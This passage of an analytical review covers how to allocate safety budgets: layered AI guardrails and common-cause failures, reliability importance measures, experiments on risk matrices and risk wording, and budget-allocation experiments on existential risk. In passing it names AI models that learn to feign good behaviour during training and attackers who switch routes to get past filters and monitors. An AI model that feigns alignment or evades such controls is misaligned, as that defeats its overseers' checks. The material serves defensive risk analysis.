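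His argument covers cases where the benefits add up on average. Suppose controls P and Q both rely on the same unproven assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. The assumption has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each control removes 40 units of risk; if not, neither removes any. Control R removes 36 units if an independent assumption holds, which also has a 50% chance. P and Q together remove 40 units on average, and P and R remove 38, but P and Q have a 50% chance of achieving nothing, against 25% for P and R. Someone who cares only about the average should buy P and Q, while someone willing to give up a little of the average to make total failure less likely should buy P and R, as an investor might hold shares in several industries. X and Y are a simpler case, since nobody has a reason to pay for both.

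Rescoring the list after each purchase fixes the example with the two filters, because once the organisation owns X, the value of Y drops to zero and Z ranks first. But rescoring does not always work. Suppose two specialised controls each stop a separate 30 units of harm, and a general control stops 20 of each 30, or 40 in all. An organisation that buys two controls by following the rescored list would choose the general control first, then either specialised control for another 10 units, stopping 50 in total. Buying both specialised controls would have stopped 60.

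Lists also undervalue controls that work only in combination. An alarm that nobody answers removes no risk, and neither does a response team that never hears of an incident. Each would score zero on its own, so no list would start with either, however much they would achieve together. Cox's remedy is to choose a portfolio, which means scoring whole sets of controls and picking the best set the organisation can afford. This requires estimating what each plausible combination would achieve, which is much more work than scoring each control.

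### The arithmetic of layers

AI developers often stack controls so that a harmful request must get past several of them. This approach is called defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it as increasingly popular in AI safety. If harm requires every layer to fail, and the layers fail independently, the chance of harm is the product of their failure rates.

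If an input filter misses 50% of attacks and a monitor misses 10% of those that reach it, 5% of attacks get past both (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The filter is the weaker layer, but the same absolute improvement removes five times as much risk when made to the monitor. Cutting the filter's failure rate from 50% to 45% leaves 4.5% of attacks getting through, while cutting the monitor's from 10% to 5% leaves 2.5%. This is because the filter passes half of all attacks on to the monitor, and the monitor lets through only a tenth of the attacks it receives.

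The weaker layer may still be the better investment. The filter's failure rate has to fall by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%, to match a cut of 5 points in the monitor's. That may well be easier, since a good monitor's remaining failures are probably the hardest to prevent. Halving either failure rate halves the risk, so if the same spending would cut either rate by the same proportion, the choice makes no difference.

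### Shared failures

Multiplying failure rates assumes that the layers fail independently, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Dung and Mai calculate that ten layers, each with a failure rate of 0.1, would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent. If they always failed under the same conditions, the combined failure rate would be 0.1, so nine of the ten layers would add no protection.

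They then ask which of seven failure modes could defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one are all inexpensive, but they share five of the seven failure modes. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to feign good behaviour. Another technique has AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and another finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These two share only one failure mode, which is that a model may generalise from its training in dangerous ways.

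Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. Ranking techniques by quality would put the more reliable one first. Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own account, exploratory. They record whether a technique could fail under a condition but don't estimate how often it would, so their analysis can suggest where failures might overlap but can't measure the overlap.

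*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails on generative AI, contains a formula for the effect. Suppose a common cause defeats every layer in a share γ of attacks, and the layers fail independently in the rest. Then

Chance that all layers fail = γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the failure rates)

With γ at 2% and the filter and monitor above, 6.9% of attacks get through. Adding a third layer that fails 10% of the time lowers this to about 2.5%. More layers can't bring it below 2%, so an organisation that needs to guarantee that at most 1% of attacks get through has to reduce the common cause. With the original two layers, cutting γ by one percentage point removes nearly twice as much risk as cutting the monitor's failure rate by one point, and almost ten times as much as cutting the filter's by one point. *SAGE* therefore recommends layers from different vendors, with different training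 data and kinds of input. A scoring sheet with one row per control has no row for γ, so reducing γ earns no credit.

Testing the layers separately can't determine γ either. If the filter misses 50% of test attacks and the monitor misses 10%, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0 to 10%. At 10%, every attack that gets past the monitor also gets past the filter, so the filter adds no protection. Measuring the overlap requires running the same attacks against both layers and counting how many get past both.

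### Attackers who respond

Unlike storms and equipment faults, attackers can study a safety budget, which changes the value of a control in at least two ways.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past two layers of controls, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the chance per attempt to 2.5% lowers that only to 40%. For a harm that needs a single success, saying that a filter "halves the failure rate" therefore overstates the filter's effect against a persistent attacker, unless another control limits the number of attempts.

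Attackers can also change route. Suppose they can reach a model through a website, where 20% of attacks succeed, or through a programming interface, where 30% do. Informed attackers all use the interface. Lowering its success rate to 5% reduces risk by 10 percentage points rather than 25, because the attackers move to the website. Lowering the website's rate to 5% first would gain nothing, but the same upgrade gains 15 points once the interface is secure. A score for the website upgrade would therefore have to be 0 or 15, depending on what else the organisation has bought. The organisation could not learn this from past incidents, because nobody was attacking the website.

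These figures apply to an attacker who knows the success rates and can switch freely between routes. Many attackers know less, or have practical reasons to stick to one route, and the value of a control then lies between the two calculations. Accidents, such as a council chatbot giving wrong advice, involve no attacker, so the simpler calculation may be good enough.

### Scores built for marginal questions

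Reliability engineers have studied for decades how to decide which part of a system to improve. They start with a model, often a fault tree, that shows which combinations of component failures cause the system to fail. They then use the model to calculate importance measures, which score each component by its effect on the system.

The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the best-known one in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives two equivalent formulas for it. If Q is the probability that the system fails and qᵢ is the probability that component i fails, then

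Birnbaum importance = ∂Q/∂qᵢ = Q(i failed) − Q(i working)

The first version is the rate at which system risk changes as the component's failure rate changes. The second is the system's risk when the component has failed minus its risk when the component works. This difference also equals the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where the component determines the outcome. For the filter and monitor, Q is the product of the two failure rates, so the filter's importance is 0.1 and the monitor's is 0.5, which is the fivefold difference found above.

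Risk reduction worth asks what perfecting a component would achieve. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined it for the US nuclear regulator as a guide to which improvements could most reduce risk. In the usual form,

Risk reduction worth = Q ÷ Q(i working)

A risk reduction worth of 2 means that a perfect component would halve the risk. Its companion measure, risk achievement worth, compares the risk if the component fails with the present risk, which helps decide what to maintain most carefully.

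The measures can give very different results. Suppose an attacker can misuse a model either by getting past both the filter and the monitor or by stealing the model, which bypasses both. The probability of theft is 1%, and the three failures are independent. The total probability of misuse is then 5.95%.

| Control | Failure probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk removed if perfect | Risk reduction worth |
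|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.0495 | 5.95 |
| Monitor | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.0495 | 5.95 |
| Theft protection | 0.01 | 0.950 | 0.0095 | 1.19 |

Theft protection ranks first by Birnbaum importance and last by risk reduction worth. Both rankings are correct, because each percentage point of theft risk has a large effect on overall risk, but there is only one point to remove. Risk reduction worth also gives the filter and the monitor the same score, because perfecting either one would completely block the route they guard. Without the theft route, risk reduction worth would be undefined for both layers, because perfecting either one would reduce overall risk to zero, and the formula divides by the risk that remains.

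Which measure to use depends on how much the same effort would improve each component. The software company PTC's manual *Reliability Importance Analysis* recommends Birnbaum importance when the same effort would lower each failure probability by the same amount. When only components with high failure probabilities have room to improve, it recommends criticality importance, which is Birnbaum importance multiplied by qᵢ and divided by Q. Criticality importance also gives the right order when equal effort cuts every failure rate by the same proportion. Rausand describes a more realistic option, the credible improvement potential, which assumes that a component is replaced with the best one an organisation could obtain rather than a perfect one.

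None of these measures includes cost, but adding it is easy:

Risk removed per unit of cost = loss × Birnbaum importance × fall in failure probability ÷ cost

Suppose misuse would cost £1 million, and lowering the failure rate by one percentage point costs £500 for the filter and £5,000 for the monitor. The filter upgrade removes £990 of expected loss, or £1.98 per pound spent. The monitor upgrade removes £4,950, or £0.99 per pound, so it costs slightly more than the expected loss it removes. The filter upgrade is the better purchase, even though the filter's Birnbaum importance is a fifth of the monitor's.

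The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) warns that these measures usually rate components one at a time, while a decision may affect a whole group. Ten redundant filters could each score as unimportant because the other nine provide backup, yet removing all ten could be disastrous. Omissions from the underlying risk model, such as fires or human error, distort every score. The committee also criticises the cut-offs that turn scores into categories. Some plants classed a component as highly significant if its risk achievement worth was above 2 and another measure was above 0.005, while others used different numbers, and nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of reactor damage. Where possible, the committee prefers to estimate directly how each option would change the frequency of accidents.

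Dependence between failures causes further trouble. Rausand notes that the derivative version of Birnbaum's measure is unusable when components have common causes of failure, because nobody can then vary one failure rate while holding the others fixed. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the measures show what an intervention would achieve if the basic failures are independent, as a standard fault tree assumes, but otherwise may reflect a hidden common factor. For instance, skilled attackers may defeat the filter and also succeed by other means. Records would then show much more misuse when the filter fails, but even a perfect filter would not remove the attackers' other skills. Testing the same attackers with the filter on and off would give a better estimate of its effect.

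AI developers have less mature risk models than nuclear engineers. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. They do report several emerging approaches, including one that looks for the bottlenecks in an attack and estimates how much AI lowers their cost. Some marginal comparisons need little risk modelling. In the table, the monitor's Birnbaum importance is five times the filter's whatever the probability of theft, and the £1 million loss multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. A team choosing between those two upgrades therefore needs only the failure rates, the overlap between failures and the prices. It also needs the size of the loss and the number of attacks to decide whether the money would do more good against a different harm.

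## Experiments on coloured matrices and ways of stating a risk reduction

The calculations so far assume that a budget holder reads every score correctly. Psychologists test this assumption by showing randomly assigned groups the same risks in different formats and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where patients have to weigh numbers about benefits and side effects. Researchers have tested risk matrices much less.

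### Reading a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,699 people, using quotas to match the UK population by age and sex. The researchers modelled their matrix on the National Risk Register, the UK government's list of threats to the country. Its five likelihood levels run from under 0.2% to over 25%, and each covers probabilities about five times as high as the level below. As on the tenfold scales discussed earlier, moving down one level removes more risk near the top of the scale than near the bottom.

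In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight easy questions that tested whether they could read off a likelihood or an impact, and 18 that required them to compare risks, for example by picking the one whose likelihood had fallen the most.

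People did well on the easy questions, averaging 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8 depending on the format. On the comparisons they averaged 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix, 7.20 with the square one, 7.75 with the logarithmic one and 7.21 with text. After the researchers adjusted for people's skill with numbers, only the logarithmic matrix beat text, by about half a question. A register of 30 risks would be very long as text, but each display in the experiment contained only one or two risks, and the researchers suspect this is why text did about as well as the matrices.

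The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the scales. Half saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one below. The researchers also varied whether the explanation of the levels appeared in a separate key or in the display itself. This table gives the average number of comparison questions people got right, out of 18.

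| Format | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, key on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic matrix, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Logarithmic matrix, key on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, key in the sentences | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Overall, the geometric labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, or from 42% correct to 58%. Some questions asked how many times likelier one risk was than another, and participants could almost read the answer off the new labels. But the improvement remained large when the researchers left those questions out.

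The labels mattered far more than the grid. People who read a paragraph with geometric labels and a separate key did better than people who used any of the matrices labelled 1 to 5. When the easy questions were included, matrices had a small advantage, averaging 14.0 and 14.3 out of 24 against 12.9 for text. The shape of the cells made little difference. In a leaflet, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu compare a score of 7 out of 18 for the ordinary matrix with 11 for their redesigned one, and suggest that the growing cells help users visually. In the table, nearly all of this gain comes from the labels, since with geometric labels and the key on the axes, the standard matrix scored 10.86 and the logarithmic one 11.05.

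Geometric labels also make it valid to multiply levels, provided that every step on both axes is fivefold. A risk at likelihood 2 and severity 3 then scores 5 × 25 = 125, and one at likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 1 × 625 = 625, so the larger risk no longer gets the lower score. The labels still don't show the effect of a control that reduces a risk without moving it to another cell.

An organisation that chose its labels by asking staff which they preferred might keep the worse ones. In the experiment, 42% of people preferred the 1-to-5 labels and 35% preferred the geometric ones. This preference was weak, and people who had just spent 20 minutes with the geometric labels liked them about as much as the familiar 1-to-5 labels.

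### Crossing a colour border

Proto, Recchia and colleagues tested the effect of colour, which those experiments had not, in *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (2023). They expected people to overvalue a reduction that moves a risk into a different colour, compared with one that stays within the same colour, and called this the boundary-crossing effect. The board made this mistake when it praised upgrade D. The prediction came from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people decide mainly on the gist of a number ("it went from red to amber") and less on its exact value.

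The team ran two randomized studies using forced choices and willingness-to-pay questions. In a forced choice, people pick one of two risk reductions, which shows which they prefer but not how strongly. A willingness-to-pay question asks how much they would spend on a reduction, so it can put a price on the change of colour. The team also tested two colourings of the matrix, one with a single colour per cell and one with cells split between colours.

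They found some support for the effect and called it preliminary. In their conclusion, quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post on quality management, they say the effect "was not consistently found" once they included exploratory analyses of reductions at different impact levels. Researchers do not plan exploratory analyses in advance, so the results can mislead in either direction. Still, if colour biased choices in general, the bias should not depend on which column a risk is in. Proto and colleagues advise considering dropping colour only if future studies replicate the result. The leaflet, which dates from when the paper was still under review, states without this caveat that colour biased people's decisions.

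The effect was stronger among people who were good with numbers, or appeared only among them, which is the opposite of what one might expect. This matters because such people are the most likely users of risk matrices, as Sutherland and Protopopescu point out. *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (2024) reports a parallel result from an experiment on a choice between a certain deal and a risky one. When the outcomes were jobs gained, 67% of people chose the certain deal; when they were jobs lost, 59% chose the risky one. More numerate people were more likely to follow this pattern. This is a different bias, so the experiment doesn't replicate the colour result, but it makes it less surprising that skill with numbers offers no protection.

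It is also unclear whether people who favour risk reductions that change a cell's colour are making a mistake. A reader who sees a red cell may reasonably infer that someone more knowledgeable considers that level of risk unacceptable, especially when the impact scale uses words such as "significant" and "catastrophic". Within an organisation, moving a risk out of red may benefit a manager, for example through fewer reviews, even if the risk has hardly fallen. An experiment could distinguish deference to the matrix's designers from misperception of the risk by giving participants the expected losses, or by telling them that the borders between colours were arbitrary.

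Proto and colleagues suggest that colour may still help when the aim is to persuade people to act, for instance when a matrix shows the level at which mitigation must start. A budget holder choosing between upgrades needs to be informed rather than persuaded, so on this evidence an uncoloured chart is the more cautious choice. The mathematics of range compression gives a much stronger reason to avoid colour than these two studies do.

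### "Halves the risk"

The evidence on proportional reductions is older and much larger. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), by Akl, Oxman and colleagues, describes the same benefit in three ways. In its example, 10% of people with brittle bones break a hip within three years, and a drug lowers this to 5%. The drug cuts the risk by 50%, which is the proportional reduction (medical papers call it the relative risk reduction). It prevents fractures in 5 of every 100 people, which is the amount removed. Doctors must treat 20 people to prevent one fracture, which is the number needed to treat.

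The reviewers pooled 35 studies containing 83 comparisons of formats. They measured each effect in standard deviations, which makes it possible to combine studies that used different questionnaires. People found the relative reduction 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than the absolute reduction. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person shown "50%" was more persuaded than about three quarters of those shown "5 in 100". People also judged the benefit to be 0.41 standard deviations larger when they saw the relative reduction, although the uncertainty range runs from almost zero to 0.79. The reviewers found little or no difference in how well people understood the two formats.

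The number needed to treat is the closest of the three formats to what a budget holder wants. If the drug costs £300 a patient, preventing one fracture costs 20 × £300 = £6,000. But people understood this format least, so a safety team that wants to use it would do better to do the multiplication and report the cost per harm prevented.

A newer review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), covers only studies of the general public. It found that stating a risk reduction as a proportion made people more willing to act in 14 of 17 comparisons, while the other three showed no statistically significant effect. The reviewers rate this evidence as strong, and they give the same rating to the evidence that pictures mislead in a similar way. If a chart shows only the 10 people affected before treatment and the 5 affected after,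 the benefit looks larger than if the chart also shows the 90 and 95 who were unaffected. A dashboard that counts a chatbot's harmful outputs without showing the number of conversations may well have the same effect.

The people shown "50%" were more enthusiastic than the others, but this doesn't prove they were wrong, because the others may not have been enthusiastic enough. Benda and colleagues point out that their results concern how effective a treatment seems, not how accurately people judge it. The better argument against the proportional figure is that a reader given only that figure cannot tell whether a large risk or a negligible one was halved. Comparing safety controls requires distinguishing larger differences from smaller ones, and only 4 of the 205 findings in the review concern whether people can do this.

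### Guessing the missing baseline

People who read that something halves a risk may assume a starting risk. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this, using a live BBC news story from March 2019 about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers saw that eating mushrooms more than twice a week lowered the chance of the condition by 50%. Others saw that about 9 in 100 frequent eaters had it, compared with 19 in 100 people who ate mushrooms less than once a week. The study analysed completed surveys from 1,093 readers who followed a link at the end of the story.

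When readers of the "50%" version estimated the two risks, their median answers were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true figures. But their individual estimates of the higher risk were off by 16 points on average, and 97% of them did not get the figures right. Readers of the other version were off by less than 6 points, though they only had to remember numbers that the first group had to guess. The results do show how widely people's guesses vary, and a single budget holder doesn't have a crowd's median to rely on. Farmer and colleagues doubt that even the median would be accurate for rare or obscure risks, which include many of the harms that AI developers worry about.

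Newsrooms might fear that the fuller version bores people, but readers found the two equally interesting and equally easy to follow.

Readers who are given the baseline risk may still be unable to work out the absolute reduction. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which only 28% of patients could do so when given both the starting risk and the proportional change. The security team in the discussion of matrices knew that its filter stopped three quarters of attacks but not how many attacks to expect. The team should state the proportional reduction and also calculate the absolute reduction for the reader. If the yearly chance of serious misuse is between 1% and 15%, a filter that removes three quarters of it lowers it by between 0.75 and 11.25 percentage points.

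How readers would handle such a range is an open question, because Benda and colleagues found no study of differences between probabilities that tested ways of showing uncertainty. In the companion review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, they do report strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as 5 in 100 than from percentages or from "1 in 20", and that adding a graphic helps. They rate most of the other evidence on understanding as weak or insufficient.

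### Do professionals see through it?

Medical training apparently doesn't make people less sensitive to how a risk reduction is stated. Cochrane found no overall difference in this effect between health professionals and the public. Farmer and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors and patients judged a new drug that lowered mortality but had more side effects than existing ones. Among doctors, 94% called the drug effective when the reduction in mortality was stated as a proportion, and 68% did when it was stated as 2 percentage points. The figures for patients were 90% and 67%.

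Wording affected general practitioners even more in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* (2013). Asked to imagine themselves as a 55-year-old woman, 68% would take medication to halve their ten-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. Only 18% would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit. But the second wording replaces a relative reduction with an absolute one and also replaces dying with surviving. In the trial of the new drug, the share of doctors who called it effective fell from 68% to 52% when the same 2-point benefit was presented as higher survival instead of lower mortality. The survival wording therefore probably explains part of the general practitioners' response.

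Stating the amount doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave dentists on postgraduate courses in Rio de Janeiro a hypothetical case in which antibiotics improved the results of gum treatment. Most misunderstood the benefit in both formats, though slightly fewer did with absolute numbers. The dentists tended to overlook how patients would have fared without the antibiotics.

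### Showing only the difference

A report on a control can give the total risk before and after, leaving the reader to subtract, or it can show only the part that the control changes. Medical researchers call these the total and incremental formats and compare them. The total format uses two pictures made of small human figures, one for patients on the drug and one for patients on a placebo. The incremental format uses a single picture that highlights the extra patients helped or harmed.

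Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read that it affects 3 more people in 100, on top of a baseline of 10, than when they read that it affects 13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100.

In *When Does the Incremental Risk Format Aid Informed Medical Decisions?*, Tiede, Ripke and colleagues (2020) initially found that total risks were easier to understand than incremental risks, even though the incremental format saves a subtraction. They ran an online study at the University of Konstanz in which 99 people compared three painkillers. People who saw total risks answered 78% of the questions correctly, and those who saw incremental risks answered 65% correctly. These averages come from the 69 people who also returned two days later for a memory test.

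The researchers suspected the incremental format was merely unfamiliar. They recruited 222 more people and gave each of them eight rounds of practice, with a different disease and a new set of invented medicines every time. In the first round the incremental group again did worse on exact numbers. By the end it had caught up on those, and it did better on questions about the gist, such as which medicine was best overall. Telling people which answers were wrong raised scores in both formats about equally. The incremental format did not help more when people had to compare six medicines instead of three, although the team had predicted it would.

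A safety committee sees the same kind of chart every quarter, so the results after practice probably better predict how the committee would perform. An organisation that relies on experiments in which people see a new format only once may reject a format that would work well after an hour's training. However, nobody in the Konstanz experiments used a risk matrix, and Sutherland and colleagues say that research is still needed on the best way to show a risk before and after mitigation on a matrix.

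### From volunteers to safety staff

Unlike these volunteers, safety staff already know the format. In the second matrix experiment, the 359 people who said they were used to risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard one. In the first, Sutherland and colleagues found no effect of format among people with experience, but they may have had too few such people to detect one. They advise training experienced users before switching them to a new design.

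Expertise in a subject may not change how people interpret its vocabulary. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a study in Scotland, 53% of professional forecasters and 54% of forecast users took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered with a frequency. Only 18% of users put it that low when they answered with a percentage chance. Whether forecasters' answers would shift in the same way remains untested.

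Some research does involve working professionals. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz had healthcare professionals assess the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical method that let them mark their uncertainty on both axes. This tests how people place risks in a matrix, but not what a manager would buy after reading one.

The incentives differ too. A volunteer loses nothing by misreading a flood risk, while a safety manager may have months to check the figures, colleagues who will challenge them, and a personal interest in turning a square amber. The extra time and the challenges from colleagues should reduce errors, but the personal interest may add to them, so it is hard to say whether the laboratory effects would be smaller or larger at work. None of the studies that Cochrane pooled involved policy makers or measured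 what people later did. Most also asked about one treatment at a time, so someone persuaded by "halves the risk" did not have to give up anything else to choose it.

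## Experiments on dividing a safety budget

Money spent from a fixed budget on one danger cannot be spent on another. In a few recent experiments, volunteers received exact figures for several dangers and decided where to spend. Although they did not have to interpret colours or guess a baseline, their choices left more risk than necessary.

### Surviving every danger

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to protect humanity from extinction. An organisation that has lost £1 million still wants to avoid losing another, so it can add up its expected losses, as in the example of the four upgrades. After an extinction there is nothing left to protect, so what matters is the chance of surviving every danger. If the dangers are independent, that chance is a product:

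Chance of surviving everything = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a danger without extra spending, and v is the money spent on that danger. The addressability, a, is how much each unit of money raises the chance of survival.

Small improvements to very poor odds can be valuable because the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each catastrophe. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% lifts it only to 3.2%. The 5-point gain has the larger effect because it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, whereas the 40-point gain doubles it.

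The right way to compare the projects is by the proportional increase in the chance of survival. Both usual measures of risk reduction would favour the second project, which is the wrong choice. It removes 40 points of risk against the first project's 5, and it cuts its risk by two thirds (from 60% to 20%) against about a twentieth (from 96% to 91%). Under the survival measure, the next percentage point of improvement should go to the weakest point, whereas if harm occurs only when every layer fails, it should go to the strongest layer.

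A little extra money spent on a danger raises the overall chance of survival by a proportion of a ÷ s per unit spent, where a is the danger's addressability and s is the probability of surviving it. The next dollar should therefore go to the danger with the lowest ratio s ÷ a. Spending on a danger raises s, and so raises its ratio. The best plan funds the danger with the lowest ratio until that ratio equals the second lowest, then splits the money so that both ratios rise together until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out.

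In this invented example, the ratios treat the whole budget as one unit.

| Danger | Survival chance now | Gain from the whole budget | Ratio | Best share of budget | Survival chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.50 | 87.5% | 55% |
| B | 50% | 40 points | 1.25 | 12.5% | 55% |
| C | 60% | 30 points | 2.00 | 0% | 60% |

The first 75% of the budget goes to A, which raises its ratio to 1.25, and A and B share the rest equally. The chance of surviving all three dangers rises from 6% to about 18.2%, compared with 14.8% under an even split.

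### How volunteers spent 100 million dollars

Elga and colleagues asked each participant to imagine being the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce that probability. The stated aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters occurred.

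To create tasks with a wide variety of right answers, the researchers chose 120 ways of dividing the money, then searched random combinations of survival chances and addressabilities until each division was the best answer to one task. Every participant received six of the 120 tasks and had to explain each decision in writing. A comprehension check came first, and a later catch trial tested attention. For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,199 Americans online and analysed the 783 who completed it and passed the catch trial. Two later groups bring the total analysed to 2,072.

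On average, the volunteers spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one project gets everything and about 1.10 when three projects get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, the same as a 68/21/11 split. The volunteers' allocations averaged 1.03, the same as a 50/30/20 split. In the example above, giving A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget would produce a survival chance of 16.4%, about a tenth lower than the best plan's.

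The gap may be smaller for individuals than these averages suggest. Elga and colleagues describe a bias in mean allocations, and averaging makes allocations look more even. If half the volunteers put everything into one project and half put everything into another, the average is an even split that nobody chose.

The volunteers correctly gave more money to dangers that were easier to address, but they gave too little to dangers with low odds of survival. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple rule in which a project's share rises with addressability and falls with the chance of survival. The rule matched the volunteers' allocations best with weights of 2.39 on addressability and 0.97 on survival chances. Matching the best allocations required weights of 2.98 and 3.63. The volunteers therefore gave addressability about four fifths of the weight it should have had, and survival chances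 only about a quarter.

Elga and colleagues tested whether people had misunderstood the aim and tried to maximise the sum of the three survival chances, and found that this explanation did not fit the allocations. The best way to maximise that sum would be to put the whole budget into the most addressable danger.

### Three ways of wording the same task

The volunteers may have understood the problem but found the arithmetic hard. The first experiment described spending by how much it would reduce the chance of each disaster, so they had to work out the chance of survival themselves. In the second experiment, Elga and colleagues reworded the same 120 tasks for two new groups. One group, with 797 people in the analysis, saw the chance of avoiding each disaster with no extra money and with the whole budget. The other group, with 492, also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply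 that chance.

This factor would be 3, 1.8 and 1.5 for A, B and C in the table. It is one plus the budget divided by the key ratio, so it puts the dangers in the right order of priority, but it doesn't show how to divide the money. Anyone who funded only the danger with the highest factor would put everything into A. In this example that would have worked well, with a survival chance of 18%.

Neither wording helped. The average allocations correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw it failed the catch trial, compared with about a third of the other two groups.

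Elga and colleagues conclude that wording had minimal impact. But one of their tests, which compares mean allocations across the framings, could not have found an effect, because the three shares in every task add up to 100% and so always average a third. The new wordings may have made the allocations worse, since the correlation between the volunteers' allocations and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both new groups, and the fitted weight on survival chances fell from 0.97 to 0.34 and 0.40. Showing the odds of survival more prominently apparently did not lead people to give more to the dangers with the worst odds.

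### What happens when the dangers are small

When Elga posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Vasco objected that the tasks were far bleaker than reality. In one example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, leaving humanity a less than 0.1% chance of survival. Vasco argued that when every risk is 10% or lower, the chance of surviving the other dangers is close to 1, so multiplying by it changes little. A planner can then add up the reductions in each risk and fund whichever project removes the most risk per unit of cost.

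Elga replied by comparing two dangers. An extra percentage point of survival on the first is worth one point multiplied by the chance of surviving the second, and vice versa. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, a point added to the lower chance is worth 10% more than a point added to the higher one. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when every survival chance is above 90%.

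The objection is largely decisive for organisations whose risks are small, because few of them can estimate the effect of a safety project to within 10%. Spreading the money across projects is still just as wasteful. Suppose that spending the whole budget on one of three small risks would remove 1, 0.5 or 0.2 percentage points, and that the reduction is proportional to the spending. Putting everything into the first project would remove 1 point, while a 50/30/20 split would remove 0.69 points, nearly a third less.

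A later experiment suggests that people do misallocate money when risks are this small. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* (2026) describes a game of 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction". A player who went extinct lost all the bonus money they had earned and could earn no more. Before each draw, players could spend some of their earnings on protection, and every £0.02 spent halved the risk for that round.

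The first £0.02 halves the risk, which removes 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 points from a 2.5% risk. Players should therefore buy more halvings when the risk is large. Suppose a player faces one round at each risk level, 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and buys six halvings in all. Buying two in each round leaves risks of 0.625%, 1.25% and 2.5%. Buying one, two and three, in that order, costs the same and leaves a risk of 1.25% in every round. Over 99 rounds, with 33 at each level, the even split would give a 23% chance of surviving to the end and the uneven split a 29% chance.

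The researchers calculated the best investment for each choice by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the final round. Compared with this benchmark, players' spending again varied too little with the danger, as they invested too much against small risks and too little against larger ones. They also failed to adjust properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy.

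The players may have noticed that every payment "halves the risk" and overlooked how large the risk was. Readers made similar mistakes in the experiments on wording, but testing this explanation would require a version of the game that describes the same protection in percentage points.

*Decision making under extinction risk* reports more favorable results from three experiments with a related gambling task. Participants were fairly good at choosing the right kind of strategy, but they gambled more to win back losses (loss chasing), neglected what they could have earned by choosing differently, and responded too little to the size of the stakes (scope insensitivity).

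### The pull of the weakest link

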